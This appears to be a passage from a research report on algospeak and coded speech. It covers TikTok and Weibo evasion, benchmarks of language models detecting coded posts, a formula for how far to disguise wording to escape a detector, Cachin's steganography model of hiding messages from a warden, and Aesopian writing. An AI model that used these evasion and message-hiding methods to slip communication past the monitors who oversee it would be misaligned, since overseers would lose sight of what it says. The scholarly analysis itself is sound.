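Almost all of these disguises change the form of a word. Wan and colleagues left out jargon and dialect unless the writer had also encoded them, so their results provide little evidence about how models read allusion or ordinary words with a private second meaning. The reviews they studied also end in 2022, and news articles have since explained "Newspaper eat", making its meaning available to companies that collect training data.

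### From insults to politics

None of these tests used the political speech that Chinese censors look for. The tests of sound and shape used insults and hate speech, where an odd word in an angry sentence is probably an insult. A disguised post about a protest may contain no anger and make sense as a remark about the weather. To decode it, a model may need to know what happened in a particular town that week.

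The results on sound are also the oldest. Most come from GPT-4o and other models of its generation, which newer models have replaced. DeepSeek-R1's success on the idioms suggests that a current reasoning model would miss fewer of the Xiaohongshu comments, at least if it were instructed to work through the pronunciation.

A censor could also adapt C2TU to politics by replacing the list of insults with a list of banned names and events. The program used 387 toxic words in its test on the posts from Xiao and colleagues. Citizen Lab found about 50 times as many keywords on Chinese live-streaming apps, and a list that long would produce far more accidental matches for the language model to sort out. The list would also need constant updating, because a name that had just appeared in the news for the first time would be missing from both the list and the model's training data.

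## Algospeak on social platforms

Weibo users in 2012 knew that somebody was censoring their posts, but people on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram often can't tell whether the platform restricts the words they avoid. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emoji or alternative phrases to get around moderation. They had no published list of restricted words to check, so many must have been guessing.

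### Who uses it and why

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) concluded from interviews that creators use algospeak to protect videos about harmless subjects that TikTok seems not to want. The creators fear that TikTok will remove a video or "shadow ban" it, meaning show it to fewer people without telling its creator.

The team interviewed 19 creators in the summer of 2022, 15 of them American, each with 14,000 to 554,000 followers. Their topics included sex education, LGBTQ+ life, race, books and comedy. To find them, the researchers compiled 70 algospeak terms and searched TikTok for people who used them. They skipped videos that showed violence, crime or extremism, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who use algospeak to hide something harmful. Anti-vaccination groups on Facebook, for example, renamed themselves "dance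 party" or "dinner party" to keep the platform from flagging them for misinformation.

Creators can also lose income. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day. It rejected his appeals and put strikes on his account. Strikes can take away a creator's right to earn money there. TikTok didn't tell him which sentence had broken a rule. He began calling Epstein "the Island Man".

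Many of the 19 creators had learned about the filter by trial and error. Most believed that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, and several thought it checked the audio too. TikTok removed one creator's educational video about sexual assault for harassment after she wrote the word "harassment" on screen. When she disguised the word, the video stayed up. Another creator said that TikTok recommended a video on LGBTQ+ issues only on the eleventh attempt, when it contained a lot of algospeak.

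These stories are decent evidence that TikTok restricted harmless videos, but weaker evidence that a particular word was the cause. If a creator rewords a video and the repost is not restricted, the new wording may be the reason, or the moderation system may simply have produced a different result the second time. The creators complained that its decisions seemed random.

### Real filters and imagined ones

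TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, including 120 million that automated systems had flagged. People dispute whether such systems penalize posts for single words. A YouTube spokesman told BBC News that the site has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok denied suppressing posts for using particular words.

Word filters are easy to observe in search, though. Firoozfar and colleagues show a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returns no results. When Klug's team searched for their 70 terms, three brought up no videos: "ouid" (weed), "sewer slide" (suicide) and "kermit sewer slide" (commit suicide). TikTok instead displayed a reminder of its rules or a crisis helpline number. It was therefore filtering some coded words as well as plain ones. But a platform can block a search for a word and still recommend videos that contain it.

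Platforms have also suppressed certain people and topics. According to documents leaked in 2019, TikTok told its moderators to suppress content from users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok described this as a blunt measure against bullying and said it no longer used it. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta openly reduced the reach of political content. A code word might have helped users avoid Meta's policy if software had to recognize the politics from the text, but it could not have helped a user whom a TikTok moderator suppressed for being ugly.

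The evidence is thinnest for hidden down-ranking, because creators usually infer it from their view counts, which also fall when a video is dull. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey in which users most often diagnosed their own shadow bans from a drop in engagement.

Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok favors one side of a political dispute. They followed 67 accounts for 26 days in April 2026 and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour. When they counted each account once, they found no gap between the sides. Counting each hourly reading as separate evidence had made one side look suppressed, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of such a gap arising by chance. But a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so each extra reading adds little evidence. The side that looked suppressed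 had larger accounts, which matters because the researchers measured views per follower. On Israel and Palestine, it also posted mostly in Arabic.

The result makes a moderate or large bias toward either side unlikely for videos about Donald Trump and about Israel and Palestine. The researchers had too few videos on immigration enforcement, their third topic, to draw a conclusion. They also didn't test individual words, so their comparison could miss it if TikTok showed every video containing "genocide" to fewer people, whichever side had posted it. Testing for a word filter would require posting the same video with and without the word from many similar accounts, much as Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues did with homophones on Weibo.

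Users can also come to believe in a filter that probably doesn't exist. In August 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in the city. One creator filmed himself in front of a marching crowd and said he had to call it a festival or risk losing the video. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. He argues the code made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke. The coded videos then did better than plain ones, which persuaded more people that the platforms were censoring the plain ones.

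View counts don't show whether algospeak evades filters, because a coded video can also outperform a plain one if people like the code. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, a political creator who joined in the festival joke, told BBC News that she had "no clue" whether it made a difference.

"Unalive" may survive on social platforms even if moderation software detects it. Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told BBC News that platforms want content that makes advertisers comfortable, and a softer word may be enough for that.

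### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

Instagram certainly did restrict hashtags that promote eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied 2.5 million posts to see how users responded, and found that many respelled the tags. For example, "thigh gap", a sign of extreme thinness that some users treated as a goal, became "thyghgapp". Communities that used the respelled tags were also more active.

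Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) adds that posts with the new spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community. This comparison can't support the claim in the full headline that banning words "makes it worse". The ban may have pushed people into a more extreme group. Alternatively, the most committed users may have adopted the new spellings while others stopped posting, and a study of posts can't count those who stopped.

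The new spellings may also have become useful for more than evading the ban. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They note that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. Users might therefore not return to the old spellings if the ban were lifted.

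Researchers at Georgia Tech proposed that Instagram leave the tags searchable and show links to help organizations, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box. Both ideas depend on Instagram recognizing what a user is searching for, so it would still need to keep up with the spellings.

### How well language models read algospeak

In an early test of a language model on algospeak, Fillies and Paschke (2024, *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*) asked GPT-4 the meaning of 69 terms that Klug's team had collected. They left one emoji out of the scores because GPT-4 wouldn't display an answer. GPT-4 decoded 54 of the other 68 terms (79.4%). When they supplied an example sentence for each of the 14 failures, it decoded 13 more, for a total of 98.5%.

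GPT-4 decoded all 17 words with unfamiliar spellings, such as "bl00d", but only 13 of 21 emoji when it had no context. The test was easy because each prompt specified the kind of disguise to expect, and the researchers had adjusted the prompts until they worked for most terms of each kind. The terms had also appeared in news articles in 2022, and Fillies and Paschke acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned them from those articles.

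A platform must first notice that a post is coded. Firoozfar and colleagues tested how well language models do this on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two people independently marked the coded wording in every post and then settled their disagreements. The list below gives the eleven mechanisms that the researchers described to the models, with the share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 caught with and without the descriptions.

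| Mechanism | Example | Posts | Caught with plain prompt | Caught with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling | "dr*g" | 151 | 80% | 94% |
| Similar sound | "not see" for Nazi | 331 | 65% | 76% |
| Abbreviation | "DV" for domestic violence | 240 | 59% | 72% |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | "1312" for ACAB, an anti-police slogan | 63 | 59% | 95% |
| Existing word or number with a new meaning | "accountant" for sex worker | 128 | 56% | 71% |
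| New word built from parts | "covidiot" | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| Nickname | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62% | 100% |
| Euphemism or vague description | "spicy content" for porn | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for cocaine | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Picture or symbol | an ear of corn for porn | 72 | 83% | 93% |
| Another language or script | "muerte" for death | 10 | 40% | 80% |

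Excluding the two rarest mechanisms, the descriptions helped most with ciphers, which are easy to solve once a reader thinks to look for them. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.4 missed more than a quarter of the posts with abbreviations or reassigned words such as "accountant". The figures for rare mechanisms are less reliable, and a post counted as caught even if a different coded word in it led to its detection.

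With the descriptions, GPT-5.4 was 84.3% accurate, the best result in the test. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.2% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 reached 82.8%. The descriptions raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by almost six percentage points but Sonnet's by only one. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5.4 either of two older classifications of coded language, it did slightly worse than with no classification.

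Accuracy combines two kinds of error. To separate them for GPT-5.4, let c be the share of coded posts that it caught and p the share of plain posts that it correctly passed. The average of the two was 83.6%, and 44.8% of the posts were coded, so:

(c + p) ÷ 2 = 0.836

0.448c + 0.552p = 0.843

Solving these gives c ≈ 0.77 and p ≈ 0.90, so GPT-5.4 caught about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the plain ones. These rates come from the published averages and agree with the shares that Firoozfar and colleagues report separately for each group. Out of 2,000 posts, the model missed about 204 coded posts and wrongly flagged about 110 plain ones.

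The models had more trouble identifying the coded words themselves. Even with partial matches accepted, GPT-5.4 found only 62% of the coded expressions, and 29% of the expressions it marked were wrong. If the model marks the wrong words in a flagged post, a human moderator will find it hard to check its reasoning.

Firoozfar and colleagues also ran the test on 800 of the Chinese restaurant and shop reviews that Wan and colleagues collected, without adapting the descriptions to Chinese. The table's figures for Chinese reviews caught and wrongly flagged are similarly derived from the published averages, with the average precision as a further constraint.

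| Model and language | Accuracy | Coded texts caught | Plain texts wrongly flagged | Coded expressions located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, English | 84% | 77% | 10% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6, English | 83% | 80% | 14% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4, English | 83% | 73% | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 70% | 42% | 3% | 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Chinese | 81% | about 79% | about 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4, Chinese | 63% | 26% | 1% | 24% |

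The three models performed almost equally well in English but very differently in Chinese. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 rarely flagged innocent Chinese reviews, but they missed most of the coded ones. They may still have been able to understand the coded reviews, since an older DeepSeek model found 79% of those in the full collection in Wan and colleagues' own test. The difference may come from the prompts or from Firoozfar and colleagues' use of the "flash" version of DeepSeek V4. Either way, a platform can't assume that a system that works in English will work as well in another language.

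The English test also covered only written text. The creators in the 2022 interviews described whispering sensitive words, saying code words aloud and replacing words with gestures. A model that reads only captions would miss these. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers found many of the posts by searching for terms from earlier studies, which could have appeared in a model's training data.

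### Teenage slang

Young people's slang can hide harassment from adults even when nobody designed it for that purpose. Most of it is in-group jargon rather than algospeak, but a moderation system has to read it all the same. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language*, tested how well people and language models understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, the cohort born from 2010 to 2024. Manisha Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, had collected the expressions with 24 friends. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* gives the scores:

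| | Basic meaning | Meaning in context | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Alpha | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |

The four models, GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, did about as well as the parents. Newer models have replaced them and were probably trained on explanations of "skibidi" and other words that the older ones misinterpreted. The young people also had an advantage because the expressions came from their generation.

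The drop from the first column to the third is more likely to last, because a reader who knows what a phrase means still has to work out how the writer is using it. "Let him cook", for example, can encourage someone or mock him. Professional moderators failed at this almost as often as parents did, and replacing the moderators with a model of that generation would have made little difference.

### What algospeak costs its users

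Klug and colleagues found that algospeak helped creators avoid penalties but often got in the way of making good videos. The creators they interviewed also had to keep changing their vocabulary because they believed TikTok eventually recognized each term. BBC News reports that other creators avoid certain topics altogether.

Viewers may not understand the coded terms. Pearlman says that much of his audience won't know who "the Island Man" is. In early 2023, the actress Julia Fox left what looked like an unsympathetic comment on a TikTok post about "mascara". She didn't know that the word stood for sexual abuse in that post, and she later apologized. The poster had no reason to hide the meaning from her, and a careless reply about sexual abuse can hurt.

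In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied harmful coded language in Reddit discussions about climate change. They concluded that readers in general can recognize a euphemistic label, but it takes an expert to notice when someone misuses scientific jargon. Ordinary readers are therefore more likely than experts to miss a harmful claim presented as science.

A code can also keep people from getting help. TikTok recognized "sewer slide" as code for suicide, so it offered a crisis helpline to users who searched for the term. Someone who searches for a newer code word may get ordinary videos instead.

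News organizations have to be understood by strangers, which limits how they can disguise words. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which publishes in 32 languages, describes its approach in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately, so her team alters sensitive words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids euphemisms and substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group. Fillies and colleagues describe a threshold beyond which disguised words become incomprehensible, and Deutsche Welle stays well below it. However, altered spelling is the type of disguise that GPT-4 decoded without error.

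## The trade-off between being understood and being detected

A creator who disguises words more heavily than Deutsche Welle does may get past the software but confuse the audience. Fillies and colleagues model this trade-off mathematically. In their model, a writer decides how much to alter the wording of a message that is meant for human readers but also monitored by a moderation system. The right amount depends on how much the readers already have in common with the writer.

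### What writers and readers share

Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, gives a stricter definition of the term than "things that both sides know". A fact p is common ground in a group if there is some basis b for it, such that:

1. everyone in the group has the information that b holds
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information
3. b indicates p to everyone

Clark's example is a shell that he and his son examine together on a beach. Each sees the shell and sees that the other sees it too. For "unalive", the shared basis could be the word's constant use on TikTok. Regular viewers have seen it there and can assume that other regular viewers have too.

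People can have common ground because they belong to the same community, such as ophthalmologists or baseball fans, or because they have shared experiences. Both kinds of common ground produce vocabulary, such as a community's jargon or a couple's private expressions. In one of Clark's examples, a couple used "Let's go for a bike ride" as an invitation to smoke marijuana.

Writers are fairly good at guessing what their readers know. Clark describes an experiment in which Columbia University students estimated how many of their fellow students could identify each of fifteen public figures. Their estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true figures. The students were biased toward their own knowledge, since those who could name General Alexander Haig thought him much more recognizable than the others did. A writer can use this sense of an audience to choose an allusion, but nobody has a comparable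 sense of what a platform's software will recognize.

An eavesdropper can understand speakers without sharing their common ground if she has the information behind it. Clark imagines a spy who learns as much about a woman as the woman's friend knows. The spy is not her friend, because she and the woman have no experiences in common, but she could follow the friends' conversation. A language model that reads posts is in much the same position.

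### Two falling curves

Let d be the amount of alteration, for instance the number of disguised words in a sentence. U(d) is the share of readers in a particular group who recover the meaning, and D(d) is the probability that the detector flags the post. Fillies and colleagues propose that both fall along S-shaped curves as d rises. The first alterations make little difference, the next few make a large one, and after that few readers remain to be lost. The readers' curve is

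U(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − r)))

where r is the level of alteration at which half of the readers still understand, and a determines how steeply the curve falls. Readers who share more with the writer have a higher r. The detector's curve has the same form, with its own threshold m in place of r.

A post succeeds with a reader only if the detector passes it and the reader understands it. The writer therefore looks for the d that maximizes

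U(d) × (1 − D(d))

The following example is not from the paper, and its numbers are invented. Suppose half the readers still understand a post with 4 altered words, the detector still catches half the posts at 2.5 altered words, and both curves have a steepness of 1.5.

| Altered words | Readers who understand | Posts that escape the detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 31% |
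| 3 | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| 3.25 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 5 | 18% | 98% | 18% |

The best level is 3.25, halfway between the two thresholds. This is true whenever the curves are equally steep. Writing g for the gap r − m, the best share that a writer can achieve is then

[1 / (1 + exp(−ag/2))]²

With a = 1.5, this is 57% for a gap of 1.5, 25% for no gap and 6% for a gap of −1.5.

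The formula depends only on the gap between the thresholds. If the readers and the detector both become able to decode one more altered word, the writer has to alter one more word to get the same result. The writer gains when the readers learn something that the detector doesn't, and loses when the detector learns it first. The gap matters more when the curves are steeper. With a = 3, the best share is 82% for a gap of 1.5 and about 1% for a gap of −1.5.

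According to Fillies and colleagues, the best level is typically just below the readers' threshold. If the curves are equally steep, this is true only when the gap is positive and small. When the gap is negative, the best level is above the readers' threshold, where most readers no longer understand the message.

The formula probably makes the writer's position look better than it is. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that comprehension and detection are independent, but a post that is easy for readers to understand is likely to be easy for a detector too. The formula also gives a detected post the same value as one that nobody understood, which is zero. That may be fair for a comedian who loses a video, but it understates the harm to a dissident who could go to prison. At the best level in the table, the detector catches about one post in four. To reduce the risk to 1%, the writer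 would have to alter between five and six words, and only 9% of readers would understand the post.

### The experiment

Fillies and colleagues estimated the curves from their experiment with disguised statements about COVID-19. For each of the 20 statements, GPT-4o picked the six words that most identified it as misinformation. A researcher then disguised these words in five steps, starting with the most important, until about half of the sentence was disguised. Doing this with seven methods produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 items.

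The seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, were tested separately on restoring the words and on recognizing the misinformation. No human readers took part, so the models stood in for both the audience and the detector.

The table gives the thresholds for GPT-4o-mini. Each figure is a number of steps, and one step is roughly one disguised word.

| Method | Half of statements escape detection at | Model restores only half at |
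|---|---|---|
| Respelling that produces a non-word | not reached | not reached |
| Respelling that produces another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike | 5.2 (beyond the range tested) | not reached |

Respelling a word as a non-word barely reduced detection, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the fifth step. Code words reduced detection more than any other method in all seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast missed half of the statements after 1.7 code words.

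The paper lists the code-word threshold for GPT-4o-mini as 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper also reports that four code words hid 80% of the statements from this model. With the paper's estimated steepness, a threshold of 2.7 would predict 87%, and 3.7 would predict 61%.

Code words and paraphrases were also the hardest to restore. Each of the seven models lost the ability to restore code words before it lost the ability to detect the misinformation, so the gap was negative for all of them, from −0.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast to about −2 for several others. GPT-4o-mini's curves imply that a statement with one code word would be both understood and undetected only 2% of the time.

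The negative gap describes a reader who shares nothing with the writer. Real code words must do better, because their intended readers already know them. The restoration test was also harder than the detection test, because a model had to produce nearly the original word to pass it but could detect misinformation without decoding anything. This penalized paraphrases most, since a reader can understand "passed away" without guessing whether the writer started from "died" or "perished".

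All 700 items were false, so a model that called everything misinformation would have had a perfect detection score. The two smallest models, with 8 billion parameters each, kept flagging statements until they contained 2.6 or 2.7 code words, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at fewer. The smaller models may just have been more likely to flag anything odd.

The S-shaped curve fitted the detection results fairly well. As disguise increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and restoration fell significantly in 33. The curves fitted badly where the disguise hardly affected the models, as with respelling, and each curve is based on only six points.

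All seven models restored abbreviations more easily than paraphrases, and only two kept detecting misinformation for longer when the disguise was an abbreviation. These results don't support the suggestion by Fillies and colleagues that moderators would benefit if writers moved from paraphrases to more rule-bound disguises such as abbreviations, because detection would rise and comprehension would fall. The suggestion might still be right for human readers, who didn't take the test.

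### Can a model learn whatever strangers can learn?

Strangers have to be able to learn algospeak meant for a mass audience. They pick it up from other posts, replies that explain it and articles about it. A company can train a language model on the same material, so it seems that a model can learn any code that strangers can. In the formula, the gap for a public code would eventually close or turn negative, leaving the writer with 25% at best.

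The results for algospeak support this for decoding. GPT-4 worked out most terms without context and nearly all the rest from one example sentence each. A model may even have an advantage over a human stranger. Clark distinguishes the inside information that members of a community have from the outside information that other people have about them. For example, he assumes that any New Zealander can name the country's prime minister, though he can't. A language model's training text comes from far more communities than any one person is an insider in.

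However, people also learn from things that nobody writes down. Clark's examples of common ground include a scream from the next room and the way cold wind feels to a skier. Neighbors who all heard an explosion can refer to "last night's noise" and understand each other. A model that reads only their posts has to infer what happened from later posts, unless someone describes it. Such codes are local and usually short-lived, so whether a model can learn them in time depends largely on how many examples it needs.

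Learning a code word is also easier than detecting its use. Even after a model has learned that "accountant" sometimes means a sex worker, it still has to determine which meaning applies in a given post. GPT-5.4 often missed reassigned words like this. A follower who has read a writer's posts for months would do better, but that advantage may not last, because the platform could give the model those earlier posts too, at extra expense.

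Detection also depends on how many innocent posts the operator is willing to flag. An operator that accepts many false positives raises the detector's threshold without the model learning anything. The formula leaves out these false positives because it counts only coded posts. A platform that depends on ordinary conversation can't flag every mention of an accountant, so a public code can keep working for a while after the model has learned it.

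### A secret agreed in advance

The couple who spoke of bike rides were protected differently, because there was no public explanation of their code to learn from. Cryptographers have studied a pure form of this case, where two people agree on a secret before anyone starts to watch them.

Steganography is the art of hiding a message so that nobody can tell it exists. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, illustrates it with the "prisoners' problem", which G. J. Simmons introduced in the 1980s. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden, Eve, reads every message they exchange and will send them to a high-security prison if she finds any sign of a hidden one. In Cachin's version, Eve may know exactly how the prisoners' method works and lacks only the secret key they share.

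Cachin then defines what it means for such a method to be secure. Let C(x) be the probability that Alice sends message x when she has nothing to hide, and S(x) the probability that she sends it when she does. The relative entropy measures how far apart the two distributions are:

ε = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x)), summed over all possible messages x

If the distributions are identical, ε is 0 and the method is perfectly secure. Eve can't tell from reading a message whether it hides another one, however intelligent she is. If ε is greater than 0 and Eve never accuses an innocent sender, she still misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε).

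Repeated use can expose a code that is almost undetectable in a single message. Suppose ε is 0.1. Eve then misses at least 93% of single messages. But if Alice hides something in each of 100 independent messages, the minimum probability that Eve misses them all drops to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%.

Eve's best strategy is to compare how probable a message is if Alice is hiding something with how probable it is if she isn't. This resembles the way C2TU, the program that unmasks Chinese homophones, compares two wordings of a sentence. Both comparisons need a good estimate of how people normally write, which language models are very good at producing.

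Most algospeak falls far short of Cachin's standard, because a word like "unalive" is much more common in posts about death than in other posts. An ordinary word given a new meaning comes closer, but only if the writer uses it as often as other people do and in the same kinds of sentences. Events also affect what looks innocent, so Cachin includes outside information such as the news or the local weather. For example, a message about umbrellas might attract attention in a drought but not on a wet day.

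Cachin warns that the definition is only as good as its description of innocent messages. Random characters would be perfectly hidden among other random characters, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random characters.

*Public-Key Steganography* points out that in models like Cachin's, two people who share no secret can't hide messages securely. If Bob, the recipient, has only public information, then Eve, the eavesdropper, has it too, and these models don't limit her computing power. The argument about strangers and language models has the same structure, although a real censor has limited time and computing power. The paper then shows that Alice, the sender, and Bob can establish a secret while Eve watches, if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for her to solve. Modern encryption relies on similar assumptions, but none is available for wordplay.

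A secret agreed in advance works only among the people who received it, and any of them can leak it. It may also express very little. The couple's phrase, for example, could convey only one invitation to one person.

### Hand-made ciphers

People have often tried to say more by agreeing on a cipher, a rule for turning any message into symbols. Many ciphers that people once worked out by hand now give little protection. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters that gave the positions of French and allied troops. The model took six hours, and Church said he had to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

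Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution. He said in October 2026 that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

Some of these ciphers had survived mainly because nobody had spent the time to break them. Church said that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers "often sit unattended". Traditional methods could have broken the 1809 letter too, but perhaps only after weeks of work. A cipher that relies on the time an expert would need to break it is much weaker when a model can do the work overnight.

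AI is also better suited to breaking ciphers than to interpreting coded speech. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, the security expert Schneier (2026) comments that AI is good at tasks that involve "lots of searching and testing". His example was a 370-year-old cipher that Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved in 44 minutes, although a reader of his blog linked to a document disputing the solution. Anyone can see that a page of symbols hides something, and a wrong key usually produces gibberish. A coded phrase such as "Let's go for a bike ride" makes sense as ordinary speech, so a model has no reason to look for a hidden meaning and no easy way to confirm a guess.

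The amount of evidence matters too. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years, because AI has less relevant data to work with. A phrase that two people agreed on in private and used only once would leave AI even less data.

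## Dissident and in-group jargon

A dissident who writes for thousands of strangers can't agree on a code with them in advance, and some of them may be informers. She has to disguise her meaning using things her readers already know. Russian writers have long practice at this because the state has censored them for most of the history of modern Russian literature.

### Aesopian language

Russians call the technique "Aesopian language", after Aesop, the Greek author of fables. Loseff (1984) writes in *On the Beneficence of Censorship* that the satirist Saltykov-Shchedrin probably popularized the term in the 1860s. Loseff defines it as a literary system that lets author and reader communicate while concealing forbidden content from the censor. He had written this way himself before he emigrated from the Soviet Union.

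An Aesopian text uses screens to conceal its second meaning and markers to draw the reader's attention to it. Loseff's main example is Bella Akhmadulina's poem "Saint Bartholomew's Night". On the surface, it is about children born near the massacre of French Protestants in 1572. Soviet readers could take it to be about their own generation, which grew up during Stalin's terror.

The French setting is the screen. One marker is the word "executed", which fits the work of Stalin's police better than the killings of 1572, most of which were carried out without formalities. Another is the sarcastic ending, which dismisses the dead as a mere thirty thousand, when Soviet terror had killed millions. The title is both screen and marker, since Russians also use "Saint Bartholomew's Night" for massacres in general. Akhmadulina never mentions labor camps, because every detail has to be believable in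 sixteenth-century France.

Loseff also describes censorship as a filter on a communication channel. A text T consists of acceptable material (T₁), forbidden material (T₂) and noise (N), meaning the author's lapses of craft:

T = T₁ + T₂ + N

A censor removes forbidden material but passes permitted text with stylistic flaws, because policing bad writing isn't his job. Forbidden material therefore has to look like bad writing to reach the reader. Arkady Belinkov used this method in a book about the writer Yury Tynyanov, which the censors approved in two editions. Its chatty digressions were about despotism in general and Soviet despotism in particular, but the censors apparently took them for a lapse of style.

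Belinkov also relied on the censors' ignorance. He insulted Mikhail Sholokhov, the regime's favorite novelist, with two words so obscure that the standard Russian dictionaries didn't list them. A language model would probably know both. It could also check every digression in a book for allusions, which would take a human censor too long. But many books contain clumsy digressions that allude to nothing, so this would produce a lot of false positives.

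Sometimes the marker is in the situation rather than the words. In November 1975, Soviet television broadcast a holiday concert performed in front of government leaders. Iosif Kobzon, a popular Jewish singer, sang about migrating birds and not wanting to leave his native land. Many Soviet Jews were trying to emigrate at the time. According to Loseff, millions of viewers understood at once that the government was telling Jews that loyalty would be rewarded. The choice of a song that nobody had performed for some twenty years alerted them. A model given only the lyrics would have had no basis for detecting the message.

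Readers usually learn nothing new from Aesopian literature. A reader who recognizes a poet's veiled tribute to the banned novelist Solzhenitsyn already knows who Solzhenitsyn is and probably admires him. Loseff thinks the reward is the pleasure of seeing authorities outwitted. Everyday Aesopian speech can be more practical. In one telephone conversation he describes, a bored caller asks for something to read, and his friend offers Gorky's story "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka". The offer was odd because every educated Russian had read the story, and its Russian title sounds a little like *The Gulag Archipelago*, Solzhenitsyn's banned history of the camps. Anyone who decoded the call would have learned who owned a copy.

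Loseff believed that writers always stay ahead of the censor because their devices look different each time. He was still careful about exposing these devices, and discussed writers who lived in the Soviet Union only if the authorities had already denounced them or they had recanted.

### Writing between the lines

*Aesopian* writers left hints that a whole public could catch, whereas the political philosopher Leo Strauss was interested in authors who wrote for only a few of their readers. In his 1941 essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing*, he argues that persecution can't stop a writer from publishing forbidden views if the writer can put them "between the lines".

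Leo Strauss imagines a historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the official doctrine. The historian publishes an attack on liberalism, which nobody would forbid. He has to state the liberal view before attacking it, and he does so in a dull, pedantic style. But at the core of the argument he writes three or four lively sentences that put the liberal case better than liberals ever did. The rest of the book repeats the ruling party's most violent slogans. An intelligent young reader notices the lively passage, rereads the book and is disgusted by the slogans.

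The method depends on the assumption that thoughtless people read carelessly. Strauss anticipates the objection that a clever, careful reader might denounce the author, and replies that such literature could not exist if thoughtful people were no more trustworthy than others. Neither assumption protects a writer from a language model, because the model doesn't skim boring chapters and its operator can have it report whatever it finds.

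Careful readers can also be wrong. Strauss forbids reading between the lines wherever it would be less exact than not doing so, and he wants interpreters to start from what the author explicitly says, but he still expects scholars to disagree. Researchers can test a model on homophones because they know which word the writer replaced, but they may have no known answer to check against for a book like the historian's.

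### Hidden transcripts

The political scientist James C. Scott studied how slaves, serfs and peasants talk. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), an essay on his work, explains his distinction between two kinds of speech. The public transcript is the mostly deferential speech that subordinates use in front of the people who dominate them. The hidden transcript is what they say among themselves. In their quarters, for example, slaves could voice the anger they had to hide from their masters.

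Speech in the slave quarters didn't need a code because the masters weren't there. People need disguise when they bring some of this private speech, the "hidden transcript," into public. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott distinguishes disguising the messenger from disguising the message. English farm laborers in the 1830s demanded the destruction of threshing machines in plain terms, but they came at night in disguise so that nobody could identify them. Someone telling a folktale about a trickster who outwits the strong doesn't hide their identity, but the tale's message is ambiguous.

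Outsiders have trouble interpreting ambiguous coded speech. In *The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Scott writes that interpretation is easier with access to the hidden transcript, which is what a subordinate group says out of the hearing of those in power. Without it, scholars have to look for guilty meanings "much in the way an experienced censor might". Online, part of the hidden transcript is on forums that anyone can copy.

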